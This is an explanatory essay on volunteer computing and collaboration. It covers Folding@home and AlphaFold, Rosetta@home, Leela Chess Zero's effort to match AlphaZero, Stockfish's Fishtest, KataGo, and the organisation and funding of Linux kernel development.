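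The team used Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as volunteers' computers to find the opening. It started with an algorithm called FAST, which runs a batch of simulations, builds a Markov state model, picks the most promising shapes and starts the next batch from those. For SARS-CoV-2, the team ran 22 rounds of 22 simulations on Azure, and each round had to wait for the one before. It then sent the varied shapes to volunteers for the step that needed sheer volume. They added more than a millisecond of simulation, enough to estimate how often each shape occurs. Voelz and colleagues put the cloud bill at about $70,000 and say that conventional simulations would have cost over $3 million to capture the same movement.

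An efficient simulation method could also make up for having less computing power. Rommie Amaro's laboratory captured more than 300 openings of the spike protein with 130 microseconds of simulation, about an eighth of the volunteers' total for that protein, according to *Probing Mechanisms of Binding and Allostery in the SARS-CoV-2 Spike Omicron Variant*. The laboratory used a technique that repeatedly copies the simulations that make progress and drops the redundant ones.

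The second result was a list of more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, hollows that are missing from laboratory images and appear only when the protein moves. Each is a place where a drug might attach. Two are on the main protease, an enzyme that the virus needs to cut its proteins to size. Another, on a protein called Nsp16, exists in other coronaviruses but not in the similar human proteins, so a drug aimed at it might work against several coronaviruses with few side effects. These pockets are only leads until someone makes a molecule that fits. Laboratory experiments have confirmed other pockets that the project predicted, in an Ebola protein and in enzymes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

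Folding@home came closest to a medicine in the COVID Moonshot, an international project to develop a patent-free pill against the virus's main protease. Experiments at Diamond Light Source, a British research facility, had identified small molecules that stuck to this enzyme. Chemists proposed improvements, and the volunteers' computers calculated how tightly each candidate would bind, so that the chemists could make the most promising ones first. These calculations take so much computing that researchers usually do only a few dozen at a time. Folding@home did them for tens of thousands of candidates, since each could run separately. The Moonshot won a $10 million grant, and by 2023 its compounds were heading towards clinical trials, but the project's timeline lists no trial since then. Vaccines and other drugs arrived much sooner, so its effect on the pandemic was probably small.

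### A better method on a small cluster

In November 2020, a few months after Folding@home's peak, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14. CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams use amino-acid sequences to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. It scored 244 points on the contest's combined scale, against 91 for the next team. Its predicted backbone positions were typically off by about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

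DeepMind's 2021 paper in Nature explains how AlphaFold works. The system first searches databases for the same protein in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to be matched by a change in the other. A neural network combines such clues with what it has learned from known structures and outputs a position for every atom, without simulating the folding.

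DeepMind did AlphaFold's final training run on 128 cores of its third-generation AI chips, the TPU v3, in about 11 days. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is less than 10^22 FLOP, and Folding@home's network performed that many operations in a few hours in 2020. The two kinds of arithmetic aren't interchangeable, and the total leaves out the experiments that led to the final design. Volunteers had supplied protein science with computing for twenty years when DeepMind solved one of the field's best-known problems on hardware that would fit in a small room. A hundred times more volunteers wouldn't have solved it, because they lacked the method.

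DeepMind had a small, excellent team and a good idea, but it couldn't have built AlphaFold without the Protein Data Bank, the free public archive that AlphaFold learned from. Laboratories around the world have deposited the structures they determine there since 1971. By the time AlphaFold was trained, the archive held about 170,000 structures, most of them from slow, expensive experiments. It is as much a pooled effort as any volunteer computing project, although professionals did the work and public funders mostly paid for it.

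### Rosetta@home, the direct competitor

AlphaFold's real rival among volunteer projects was Rosetta@home, which tried to predict protein structures. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington started it in 2005 on BOINC. *Better together* recalls that structure prediction was much less tractable then and computing was scarce. The program assembles a trial shape from fragments of known proteins, scores its energy, makes random changes and keeps those that help. Each volunteer's computer begins from a different random start, and the laboratory looks for the lowest energies across all the results. The search divides perfectly among computers, but there are so many possible shapes that for most proteins it doesn't find the right one.

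Baker's group, which by then also relied on neural networks, came second to AlphaFold at CASP14. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its approach, the group released RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. The academic lab had narrowed a huge gap within a year with a new model trained on its own GPUs, without the volunteers' help.

Rosetta@home has lost most of its volunteers. It had about 55,000 active computers in September 2020. On 18 June 2026, Baker Lab's *CPU performance* (2026) listed 35, with a combined peak of 7.7 teraFLOP/s. The page shows only three processor models, each with at least 11 machines, so it probably omits rarer ones. But in Baker Lab's *Top hosts*, which ranks machines by recent work, the 681st had a near-zero score of 0.10, so at most a few hundred computers can have been doing serious work. BOINC's general decline explains some of this loss, but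 Rosetta@home has lost a much larger share of its machines than BOINC as a whole, most likely because the laboratory has less use for them.

Pooling people's judgement held up slightly better. In Foldit, an online game from the same research community, players fold proteins by hand. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) reports that AlphaFold had not yet removed the need to test predictions against Foldit players' solutions, and that the game was moving into designing new proteins.

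### What is left for Folding@home

AlphaFold does a different job from Folding@home. It usually predicts one shape for a protein, the one that laboratory images would most likely show. It doesn't predict how often the spike opens, how long a pocket stays open, or which of a thousand candidate drugs binds most tightly. Cryptic pockets illustrate the difference, since laboratory images don't show them and AlphaFold was trained on those images.

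A reliable protein structure mainly gives simulations a better starting point. In 2020, Zimmerman and colleagues had no experimental structures for several coronavirus proteins and had to model them on related ones. Folding@home has since adopted AlphaFold's predictions as starting points, which lets it simulate proteins whose structures nobody has determined experimentally.

Folding@home's public image suffered more, because many people thought the project was predicting protein shapes. In March 2020, Williams's *Crowdsourced Protein Simulation Exceeds Supercomputers' Power* described it as an effort to predict folding from an amino-acid sequence, which is almost exactly what AlphaFold did eight months later. The project's name adds to the confusion. On the other hand, a study of more than 400 active participants found that many had friends or relatives with the diseases the project studies.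 AlphaFold hasn't cured those diseases, so these participants may still have a reason to contribute.

Folding@home was running at 12.9 native petaFLOP/s, or 24.8 in x86 terms, on 31 October 2025, the date of the latest count, according to LIMSWiki. That is 1% of its April 2020 peak. If the project still assumes the same speed per device, the two totals imply about 6,400 GPUs and 170,000 processor cores. The GPUs are probably several times faster than the project assumes, because its figures are based on cards from before 2015. There is no published figure for 2026, but the network is presumably about the same size, and the project released a new version of its software in July.

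Whether that counts as decline depends on the starting point. Zimmerman and colleagues wrote that the pandemic increased the project's computing power about a hundredfold, which implies roughly 10 petaFLOP/s before it. Folding@home is now a little above that level, which supports Anderson's view that it held steady while BOINC shrank. But the project's timeline also records passing 100 petaFLOP/s some years before the pandemic, and compared with that figure it has lost three quarters of its power. Both earlier figures can be right only if the network had collapsed by 2019 or the counting method had changed. Either way, there's no sign that AlphaFold led volunteers to abandon Folding@home, as it seems to have done with Rosetta@home.

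The longer-term threat to Folding@home is that a neural network could also learn to predict how proteins move. According to the timeline, AI models in structural biology and drug discovery have begun to train on the project's simulations. Folding@home's archive could help train a network that predicts motion well, as the Protein Data Bank helped train AlphaFold.

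## How did Leela Chess Zero catch up with AlphaZero?

DeepMind's better method for predicting protein structures left Rosetta@home's volunteers with little to do, but its better method for chess gave volunteers a new project. In December 2017 the company described AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after less than a day of training on thousands of the company's own chips. Within weeks the programmer Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero, an attempt to repeat the result on home computers. By the spring of 2019 Leela was probably as strong as AlphaZero.

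### How AlphaZero trains itself

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a number between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the search uses these outputs. The search explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation favors moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have rarely been tried, until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the result in the average value of every move on the path.

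In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move received, π, is a better guide than the network's first guess, because it takes account of what happens several moves later. The program plays both sides of the game this way, choosing moves in proportion to π, and the finished game has a result z of +1, 0 or −1. A training step then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

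loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the predicted result, the second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, a stronger search plays better games, and training on those games improves the network again.

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play AlphaZero's training games. The 2017 preprint lists 64 second-generation TPUs for training the network, while the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), lists 16. The chess run lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours.

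AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. Chess players argued about the conditions, since Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind's 2018 paper in Science reported a 1,000-game match that addressed most of the complaints. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware it had in engine championships. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer Stockfish from January 2018 and a Stockfish variant with a strong library of opening moves.

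Chess players express such results as Elo ratings. If one player is rated D points above another, its expected score per game (with a draw counting as half) is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

AlphaZero scored 57.45% in the long match, which makes it about 52 Elo points stronger than that version of Stockfish. Its 64% in the first match implies a lead of 100 points, so fairer conditions cut the lead roughly in half.

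### Dividing the work between homes and a server

Linscott built on Leela Zero, a volunteer project in which Gian-Carlo Pascutto was copying DeepMind's earlier program for the board game Go. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, a volunteer's program downloads the latest network, plays games against itself and uploads them. A central server collects the games, trains the network on them and regularly issues a new version. The training computer was donated, and a small group of developers chose all its settings, so the project distributed only the game-playing.

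Playing the games took nearly all of AlphaZero's computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gives a figure of roughly 200 positions per Leela game. If AlphaZero's games were as long, its 44 million games contained 8.8 billion positions, each of which took up to 800 network evaluations to produce. The training run used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions, and training on a position takes about as much computation as three evaluations. DeepMind therefore used about 800 evaluations on playing for every one it used on training. At the 1.77 billion FLOP per evaluation that the paper gives for AlphaZero's network, the whole run took around 10^22 FLOP.

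The games also take little data to upload. For each position, the server needs the board and the search results for about 30 legal moves. At four bytes per move, a 200-position game takes about 24 kilobytes. AlphaZero evaluated 60,000 positions a second on four first-generation TPUs, each of which DeepMind considered roughly as fast as a Titan V, an expensive graphics card of the time. One Titan V would therefore need about 11 seconds per game and would upload about two kilobytes a second, which a 1999 modem could have handled. Downloading a new network takes longer, but one the size of AlphaZero's, with 27.6 million parameters or about 110 megabytes, would take under a minute on an ordinary broadband line.

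Splitting the training step among home computers would have been infeasible. Each machine would have had to send a 110-megabyte gradient after every batch. At DeepMind's rate of about 22 batches a second, that is 2.4 gigabytes a second, a million times the traffic that the games create.

Delays do little harm either. The server trains on positions from a window of recent games, at first the last 500,000, so the network always learns from games that slightly older versions played. A volunteer who uploads a game one version late adds another of the same kind. The result of that game is still a correct result, and 800 simulations with a slightly old network usually choose better moves than the new network does without a search. Later experiments support this. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained networks on games that two quite different kinds of network had played,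 and found virtually no difference in strength. (Developers of language models can divide reinforcement learning in the same way.)

### From club player to champion

The volunteers began playing games at the end of February 2018. By the third week of April they had played more than 4.6 million, which would have taken DeepMind's chips less than an hour. In *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*, Lystad estimated Leela's strength at about 2500 on the scale used for human players, which is grandmaster level. Leela had just beaten an international master without losing a game. But it lost 13 of 20 games to Scorpio, another chess program, and once failed to win a textbook endgame.

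A few days later, in an interview with Albert Silver (2018), *Leela Chess Zero*, Linscott counted 8.2 million games. Either the number of volunteers was growing very fast or the two counts covered different things. He put Leela's rating between 2600 and 2800 and Stockfish's at about 3300. Leela's network still had half as many layers as AlphaZero's and half the width.

Leela's progress after that can be seen in its results in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online league for chess programs in which the top two play a 100-game final. Leela entered in April 2018 and did badly. In August it won the fourth division. In the next season it won three divisions in a row, reached the final in February 2019 and lost to Stockfish by one point, 49½ to 50½. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½, which *TCEC15*, a report on the season, describes as a win for the "new architecture". It won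 again in April 2020.

### Was it as strong as AlphaZero?

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could enter it in a championship against Leela. Most estimates of their relative strength instead compare how each did against Stockfish, though they played different versions of it.

| Match | Stockfish version | Score against Stockfish | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | Stockfish 8 | 64–36 | +100 |
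| AlphaZero, 2018 paper | Stockfish 8 | 574½–425½ | +52 |
| Leela, February 2019 | February 2019 | 49½–50½ | −3 |
| Leela, May 2019 | Spring 2019 | 53½–46½ | +24 |
| Leela, April 2020 | Early 2020 | 52½–47½ | +17 |

Stockfish had improved a great deal in the meantime. Laskos (2018), in the TalkChess forum thread *Alphazero news*, tested Leela at home and found that it beat Stockfish 8 heavily and lost slightly to Stockfish 10. Thomas Anderson (2018), another participant, quotes Laskos's estimate that Stockfish 10 was about 60 points above Stockfish 8. Laskos trusted only AlphaZero's games from championship openings, which put it just 31 points above Stockfish 8. On these figures, Leela was at least 57 points above Stockfish 8 when it drew level with Stockfish in February 2019. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 was between 31 and 52 points, so Leela had probably caught up by then.

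This is less certain than it sounds, for three reasons. In a 100-game final with about 20 decisive games, luck can easily move the score by four points either way, or about 30 Elo, which is as large as the differences at issue. A lead over one opponent also doesn't carry over exactly to another, especially when the programs play in such different styles. Finally, the result depends on the hardware. Leela needs a good graphics card and Stockfish uses ordinary processor cores, so testers compare their speeds with a "Leela ratio", in which 1 corresponds to DeepMind's match. Laskos's computer had a ratio of about 2.5, which favoured Leela.

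In *Leela Chess Zero*, a blogger writing as BugMeLater dates parity with AlphaZero to September 2018 but offers no evidence. That date is unlikely, because the developers' own account, *Leela in December* (2019), reports that the project had not produced a stronger player for almost six months.

Much better evidence came from DeepMind itself in 2024, when Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues entered a version of AlphaZero and a recent Leela network in the same private tournament (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). Each pair of programs played 400 games. With both running 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero was rated 2470 and Leela 2858. Leela's network was several times larger, so equal simulations gave it more computing. Monroe and Chalmers avoided that problem by showing that one of their small networks, choosing moves with no search, beat AlphaZero's network while doing an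 eighth of the arithmetic. Leela had clearly overtaken AlphaZero by then. It is less certain when Leela first drew level, but the best estimate is early 2019, 14 to 17 months after the preprint.

Leela Chess Zero may have used about 70 million games to produce the first network that its developers reported as beating Stockfish 9, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. That network was number 32406, and the estimate assumes that its run numbered networks from 30000 and used about 30,000 games per network. The ratio comes from the title of a November 2018 forum thread, listed on the Chessprogramming wiki, which mentions 10 million games and 330 networks. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, and it leaves out the earlier runs that the project abandoned.

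### Why it took more than a year

The volunteers had enough computing power to catch up much faster than they did. DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs ran for nine hours, which equals 45,000 hours on a graphics card like the Titan V. Five hundred volunteers with such cards could have finished in four days. Most had slower cards and didn't run them all day, but even with a tenth of that computing power they would have finished in about six weeks. The rest of the delay came from bugs, experiments and guesswork.

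DeepMind had published only part of its method. Linscott said that the preprint omitted a detail of the network's design that turned out to be critical for chess. The developers also had to guess several settings for the search, and they restarted training several times. The full paper came out in December 2018 with a sketch of the program's code. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists the differences the developers then found between AlphaZero and their own program.

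One difference from AlphaZero explained Leela's poor endgames. Both programs picked some of their training moves partly at random to explore more kinds of position. The preprint described doing this for every move, and Leela did so, but DeepMind's code did it only for each side's first 15 moves. Leela's training games therefore contained random blunders right to the end, and its network learned to rate drawn endgames too highly, as if the opponent might still make a mistake. Other corrections concerned how strongly the search should favour moves it had seldom tried and how it should value positions it hadn't visited.

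The developers had a test version of the program ready within days, and about ten days of experiments convinced them that AlphaZero's settings were good. The next major training run, T40, produced the network that won the championship in May 2019. New network features and software improvements also contributed, but the project had been stuck for months before the AlphaZero paper appeared. The developers noticed that contributors left during the stall and that the number rose again after a better network arrived.

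Chess also made it easy to test whether a change had worked. Each game has a clear result, and two networks can play thousands of games unsupervised. A Leela developer could get a rating overnight, whereas SETI@home needed experts to inspect its candidate signals and Folding@home needed laboratories to confirm its predictions.

Finally, Leela could catch up because DeepMind had stopped improving AlphaZero. DeepMind trained it for chess for nine hours, published the results and moved on to other problems. The 2017 preprint says that its Go predecessor had trained for 100 times as long and that the team didn't repeat that effort. A volunteer project that needed 14 months to match a nine-hour run would have had little chance if DeepMind had kept training.

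### Transformers and stored games

Stockfish kept improving, and it has beaten Leela in every final they have played since 2020. From 2022 Leela's developers responded by replacing their convolutional network, the type AlphaZero had used, with a transformer, the design behind language models. Each layer of a convolutional network combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes many layers to reach the opposite corner. A transformer lets every square draw on every other in a single layer. Monroe and colleagues also added a component that adjusts these connections to the position, so that a rook's square can draw mostly on squares a rook's move away.

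Leela's developers trained the new networks on games that volunteers' machines had already played, because generating games takes by far the most computation in AlphaZero's method. The networks learned to predict the search's moves and the games' results. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network, with 243 million parameters, on eight Nvidia A100 chips, using 500 million stored games from mid-2023 to mid-2024.

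A year's games in that archive took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate, about twenty times AlphaZero's entire run, if each game had 200 positions and each position took 600 evaluations of about 4 billion FLOP. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because a search can reuse evaluations from the previous move. A small team with eight chips could then train on the archive as often as they liked.

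The full Leela program gained more than 100 Elo points in a controlled test when Monroe and colleagues replaced an older convolutional network with a transformer of about the same size. By comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17. Leela beat Stockfish in a TCEC knockout cup and finished ahead of it in two other TCEC events, but never regained the main title.

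Leela's position has slipped a little since. In the 2025 final, Stockfish won 36 games to Leela's 21, with 43 draws, a lead of about 53 Elo points. In early 2026 Leela missed the final for the first time in several years. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the league scores as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59 to 41, its twelfth consecutive title according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. An independent rating list shows a wider gap. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes the list's April 2026 ratings as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Hardware is the most likely reason for the difference, since Leela's strength depends heavily on the graphics card.

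### Fishtest, where volunteers test ideas

Stockfish is also a volunteer project, so its lead over Leela is not a victory for centralized development. Some years before Leela, Linscott wrote Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' processors to test proposed changes to Stockfish's code. Their computers play the altered program against the current one in many fast games, and the developers keep the change if the results show a real improvement.

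Most improvements to a mature program are very small, so detecting them takes many games. A change worth 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.3%. If 60% of games are drawn, the result of a single game typically varies by about 0.32 points, and distinguishing a 0.3% gain from luck takes nearly 50,000 games. Few programmers working alone could run that many games for every idea. Monroe and colleagues report that Fishtest continually uses thousands of processor cores and tests more than 10,000 ideas a year.

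Here the volunteers' machines test programmers' suggestions instead of training a network. This makes it easy to find out which suggestions work, so people can contribute without having to persuade anyone that their idea is good. The centralized rivals were commercial programs such as Houdini and Komodo, and Stockfish beat both in finals between 2016 and 2018. Stockfish has since added a small neural network that runs fast on ordinary processors. It keeps beating Leela, but Leela's volunteers have helped to build it. BugMeLater says that Stockfish's developers have trained its network partly on Leela's games since 2020.

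### Leela Zero, KataGo and cheaper methods

Go was harder for volunteers than chess. AlphaZero needed 13 days of training for Go and nine hours for chess. Leela Zero, which Pascutto started in late 2017, closely followed DeepMind's published method for Go and relied on volunteers for the games. Within months it was the strongest Go program anyone could download, according to Albert Silver, but progress required an enormous number of games.

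David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, worked on the method instead. His program KataGo also learns from games against itself, but it learns more from each one. In the original method, the network learns only who won from the result of a game of Go. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each of the board's 361 points at the end, so it gets hundreds of pieces of feedback from each result instead of one. KataGo also plays most moves after a short search and searches longer on only a minority of them, so it finishes more games with the same computing.

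In 2019 Wu reported that KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero for Go, after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had used about 2,000 GPUs for two weeks, so Wu's method needed roughly a fiftieth of the computing. An improvement like that helps a volunteer project as much as having fifty times the volunteers, but a company can use it just as easily. Wu developed KataGo on his employer's hardware and opened its training to volunteers in late 2020. Leela Zero's run ended a few months later.

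## Who builds Linux, and why did it overtake commercial systems?

Volunteers' computers can test whether a change to Stockfish is an improvement, because a chess game has a result. Few changes to an operating system can be scored that way, so somebody who knows the code has to read them. Linux kernel developers added 18,765 changes to version 7.3 in the 63 days before its release on 18 October 2026, or about twelve an hour, day and night (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*).

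Linus Torvalds, then a student in Helsinki, announced the kernel in 1991 as a hobby. A kernel divides a computer's processor and memory among programs, and it communicates with the hardware through drivers, pieces of code that each handle one kind of device. Linux's contributors give labour, and the result is free to copy, so a programmer who repairs a driver repairs it for everyone with that device. Folding@home volunteers' computers, by contrast, have to do each simulation afresh. In 2026 Corentin Labbe traced a fault that had stopped some Wi-Fi cards from working as access points after years of service, according to BayLibre (2026), a consultancy that does paid kernel work. Other owners of those cards needed only to update to get the repair.

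### From patch to release

A change starts as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. The author emails it to the maintainer of the affected part of the kernel (networking, say, or sound) and to a public mailing list, where anybody can object. Authors often send several versions before the maintainer is satisfied. The maintainer then adds the patch to a separate copy of the kernel and puts a "Signed-off-by" line under the author's own to record who handled the patch.

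Developers regularly merge the maintainers' copies into a trial version, linux-next, to catch patches that work separately but clash when combined. After each release Torvalds opens a two-week merge window and pulls in the collections of changes that maintainers offer him. The window that closed on 1 November 2026 brought 19,671 recorded changes, or commits, about 1,400 a day, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Torvalds can't read them all, so he mostly relies on the maintainers' judgement, and they rely on reviewers they know. For the next seven weeks or so developers only fix faults, and then he releases the new version.

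### Benkler's conditions

Linux puzzled economists because its programmers had no common manager and sold nothing to one another, so it seemed to fit neither of the usual ways of organizing work. Ronald Coase had explained in 1937 that companies exist because managers can direct staff where buying each task on the open market would cost too much. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the law professor Yochai Benkler argued that people know their own skills and interests better than a manager does, so if thousands of them can look over the open tasks and choose, someone suitable will take on many of them.

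Benkler thought motivation was a minor problem, because in a large enough crowd each person need contribute only a little, for whatever private reason. He was more concerned with the limits set by the work itself. It has to divide into modules that people can produce separately. The modules have to be small, and vary enough in size that someone with a free evening and someone with a free month can each find one. Checking the pieces and fitting them together also has to take little effort.

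The kernel is easy to divide among developers, mainly because drivers make up more than half of it. Somebody who writes a driver for a sound chip doesn't need to understand file systems. But keeping the pieces separate takes work. By mid-2026, 17,038 of the 21,330 driver files in a large test build depended on one file of shared definitions, so changing even an obscure definition in it meant recompiling most of them. Uwe Kleine-König, a BayLibre developer, split the file up for version 7.2. The memory manager and the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, are much harder to divide, and a fairly small group of specialists does most of the work on them.

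The pieces also vary in size, as Benkler required. Going by the totals in Corbet (2026), *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, the average change in version 7.0 touched about 57 lines. (Jonathan Corbet edits LWN, a news site about kernel development, and has counted kernel contributions for many years.) Many changes are one or two lines long, but Cyril Chao's first contribution, a driver for a MediaTek chip, was nearly 20,000 lines.

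The kernel fits Benkler's conditions worst on integration. According to figures in Corbet (2026), *Development statistics for 6.19*, ten maintainers gave about 35% of the sign-offs in that version. The busiest, Jakub Kicinski, signed off 991 patches by other people in a 70-day cycle, or about 14 a day including weekends. Reading a patch usually takes less time than writing one, so the arrangement is still worthwhile, but it depends on the attention of a few people whom newcomers cannot replace.

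AI tools have made the shortage of reviewers more obvious. Version 6.15, in May 2025, had 262 first-time contributors (Corbet (2025)), and version 7.3 had 807. Corbet says any explanation is guesswork, but he wouldn't be surprised if many newcomers were using language models to find bugs and write patches they couldn't have managed alone. Kicinski, who works on networking, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches merged as new development for version 7.3 were low-priority, AI-driven fixes and cleanups. He described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". They now use several AI models to help review patches, but he says this help is limited. SETI@home had a similar shortage, with millions of machines producing candidate signals and only a few experts to examine them.

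### Brooks's law and Raymond's reply

Long before Linux, Fred Brooks had given a good reason to expect such a project to fail. He had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people who already understand the work have to stop and teach the new ones. Some tasks won't split, however many people are available. And if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have

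n(n − 1) / 2

pairs to keep in agreement. Ten programmers make 45 pairs. The 3,021 developers who contributed to version 7.3 would make more than 4.5 million.

Eric Raymond replied in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), after running a small email program of his own using Torvalds's methods. His "cathedral" was a project in which a few people work in seclusion and release rarely. He was thinking more of other free software projects than of companies, and Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, similarly remembers the leaders of the free GNU tools as isolated and generally unwelcoming. Torvalds ran a "bazaar," releasing early and often and taking contributions from anybody. Raymond argued that most people in a bazaar work on separate problems and hardly speak to one another. They send code and bug reports to a small core, and only the core faces the full coordination burden Brooks described.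 Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," refers to bug hunting, which splits up especially well because a thousand users will try a thousand odd combinations of hardware and software.

Raymond seems to be right about the structure. If each of those 3,021 developers deals mainly with one maintainer, the project has a few thousand working relationships to keep up instead of millions. But Brooks was writing about projects with a promised product and a date. Torvalds promises no particular feature. He releases a new version every nine or ten weeks with whatever is ready, and unfinished features wait for the next one, so the kernel can hardly be late in the sense that worried Brooks.

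Teaching newcomers also still takes effort, and many of them don't stay. Corbet followed 5,424 people who first contributed between early 2019 and mid-2022. Of these, 36% contributed to only one release, and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025. The slogan about bugs is also too strong. A flaw nicknamed Dirty COW, which let an ordinary user take control of a machine, was in the kernel's memory-management code from 2007 until 2016.

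Raymond admitted that a bazaar can't start from nothing, because people need something that runs before they can improve it. Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux, following the design of Unix, which was developed at Bell Labs from 1969. Like Leela Chess Zero, Linux began as an attempt to match something that already existed.

### Where Linux won and where it didn't

In the 1990s, supercomputers mostly ran commercial versions of Unix, such as IBM's AIX, Silicon Graphics' IRIX and Cray's UNICOS. By the mid-2000s, Linux ran more than half of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the fastest machines, and by November 2017 it ran all 500. The top two machines in November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen and El Capitan at an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, both run versions of Linux, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров*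 (2026).

On servers, Linux displaced Sun's Solaris, Hewlett-Packard's HP-UX and Digital's Unix. Oracle, which bought Sun in 2010, laid off much of the Solaris team in 2017. Hewlett-Packard's successor ended standard support for HP-UX at the end of 2025, while IBM still sells its Unix system, AIX. By 2017 Linux ran 90% of the public cloud's workload, according to the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman). In 2019 a Microsoft engineer said that customers of Azure, the company's cloud, used Linux more than Windows.

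Android phones also run the Linux kernel. Android had a little over 70% of the phone market in 2025, according to StatCounter's web-traffic data, and it helped drive Symbian, BlackBerry and Windows Phone out of the market. Linux deserves only part of the credit, because Google develops most of the rest of Android itself.

Linux has clearly failed on the desktop, where StatCounter put its share at about 4% in 2025, against roughly 70% for Windows. Shops sell computers with Windows already installed, and many popular programs don't run on Linux. Another reason is probably that contributors choose their own work. The people who ran servers were often programmers who could fix whatever annoyed them. An office worker confused by a settings menu can't send a patch, and the programmers who could may never open that menu.

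Price mattered more than technical quality in Linux's overtaking of commercial Unix. Unix makers generally sold their systems with their own expensive computers, while Linux ran on cheap PCs with Intel processors, which kept getting faster. Linux was slower to support large machines. Sun was selling a 64-processor server in 1997, but Linux ran well on machines of that class only from about version 2.6, at the end of 2003. Luck also helped. BSD, a free Unix from Berkeley, was technically ahead in the early 1990s, but a lawsuit over its code lasted until 1994 and scared people away while Linux was gaining users.

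### Who does the work now

Most kernel developers do the work as part of a job. Corbet identified 225 employers behind version 7.0, released in April 2026. Intel's staff wrote 10.8% of the changes, Google's 7.5%, AMD's 6.6%, Red Hat's 6.5% and Qualcomm's 5.6%. About 84% came from people with a known employer or from consultants. Only 4.2% came from people known to be working unpaid, and 11.7% from people whose affiliation Corbet couldn't identify, so volunteers wrote between 4% and 16% of the changes.

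Unpaid developers used to contribute a larger share of the kernel. The Linux Foundation, a company-funded nonprofit that employs Linus Torvalds, put their share of contributions at 11.8% in 2014 and 7.7% in 2016. It attributed the fall to employers quickly hiring good kernel developers.

Ranking the companies by lines changed instead of by number of changes would give a different and less fair order. AMD accounts for 17% of the lines changed in version 7.0, largely because its graphics chips need very long lists of hardware definitions.

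Companies share the cost of developing Linux. Intel paid for about a ninth of the changes in version 7.0 and got all of them. A company could use all of Linux without paying for any of the work, but a chip maker loses sales if its hardware doesn't work with Linux. A company that keeps a driver to itself also has to update it whenever the kernel's internal interfaces change. Once Torvalds has accepted a driver, whoever changes those interfaces normally updates the driver too. Each company's work reflects its own interests. In 2017 LWN found that Intel mostly worked on support for its own hardware and left the core of the kernel to others, while Red Hat, which sells Linux to businesses, worked throughout the kernel. Developers of unknown affiliation made 22.6% of their changes in the "staging" area, which holds drivers that still need cleaning up.

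Linux is only partly a volunteer success. Volunteers made it good enough for companies to pay for, but paid staff did most of the work that let it overtake commercial systems. Unpaid programmers had a usable system running by the mid-1990s, before large companies took much interest. Oracle brought its database to Linux in 1998, and IBM promised to spend a billion dollars on it in 2001. Linux overtook Unix on big machines mostly after that money arrived. The Linux Foundation's first study, which covered 2005 to early 2008, found nearly 1,000 developers from more than 100 companies working on each release.

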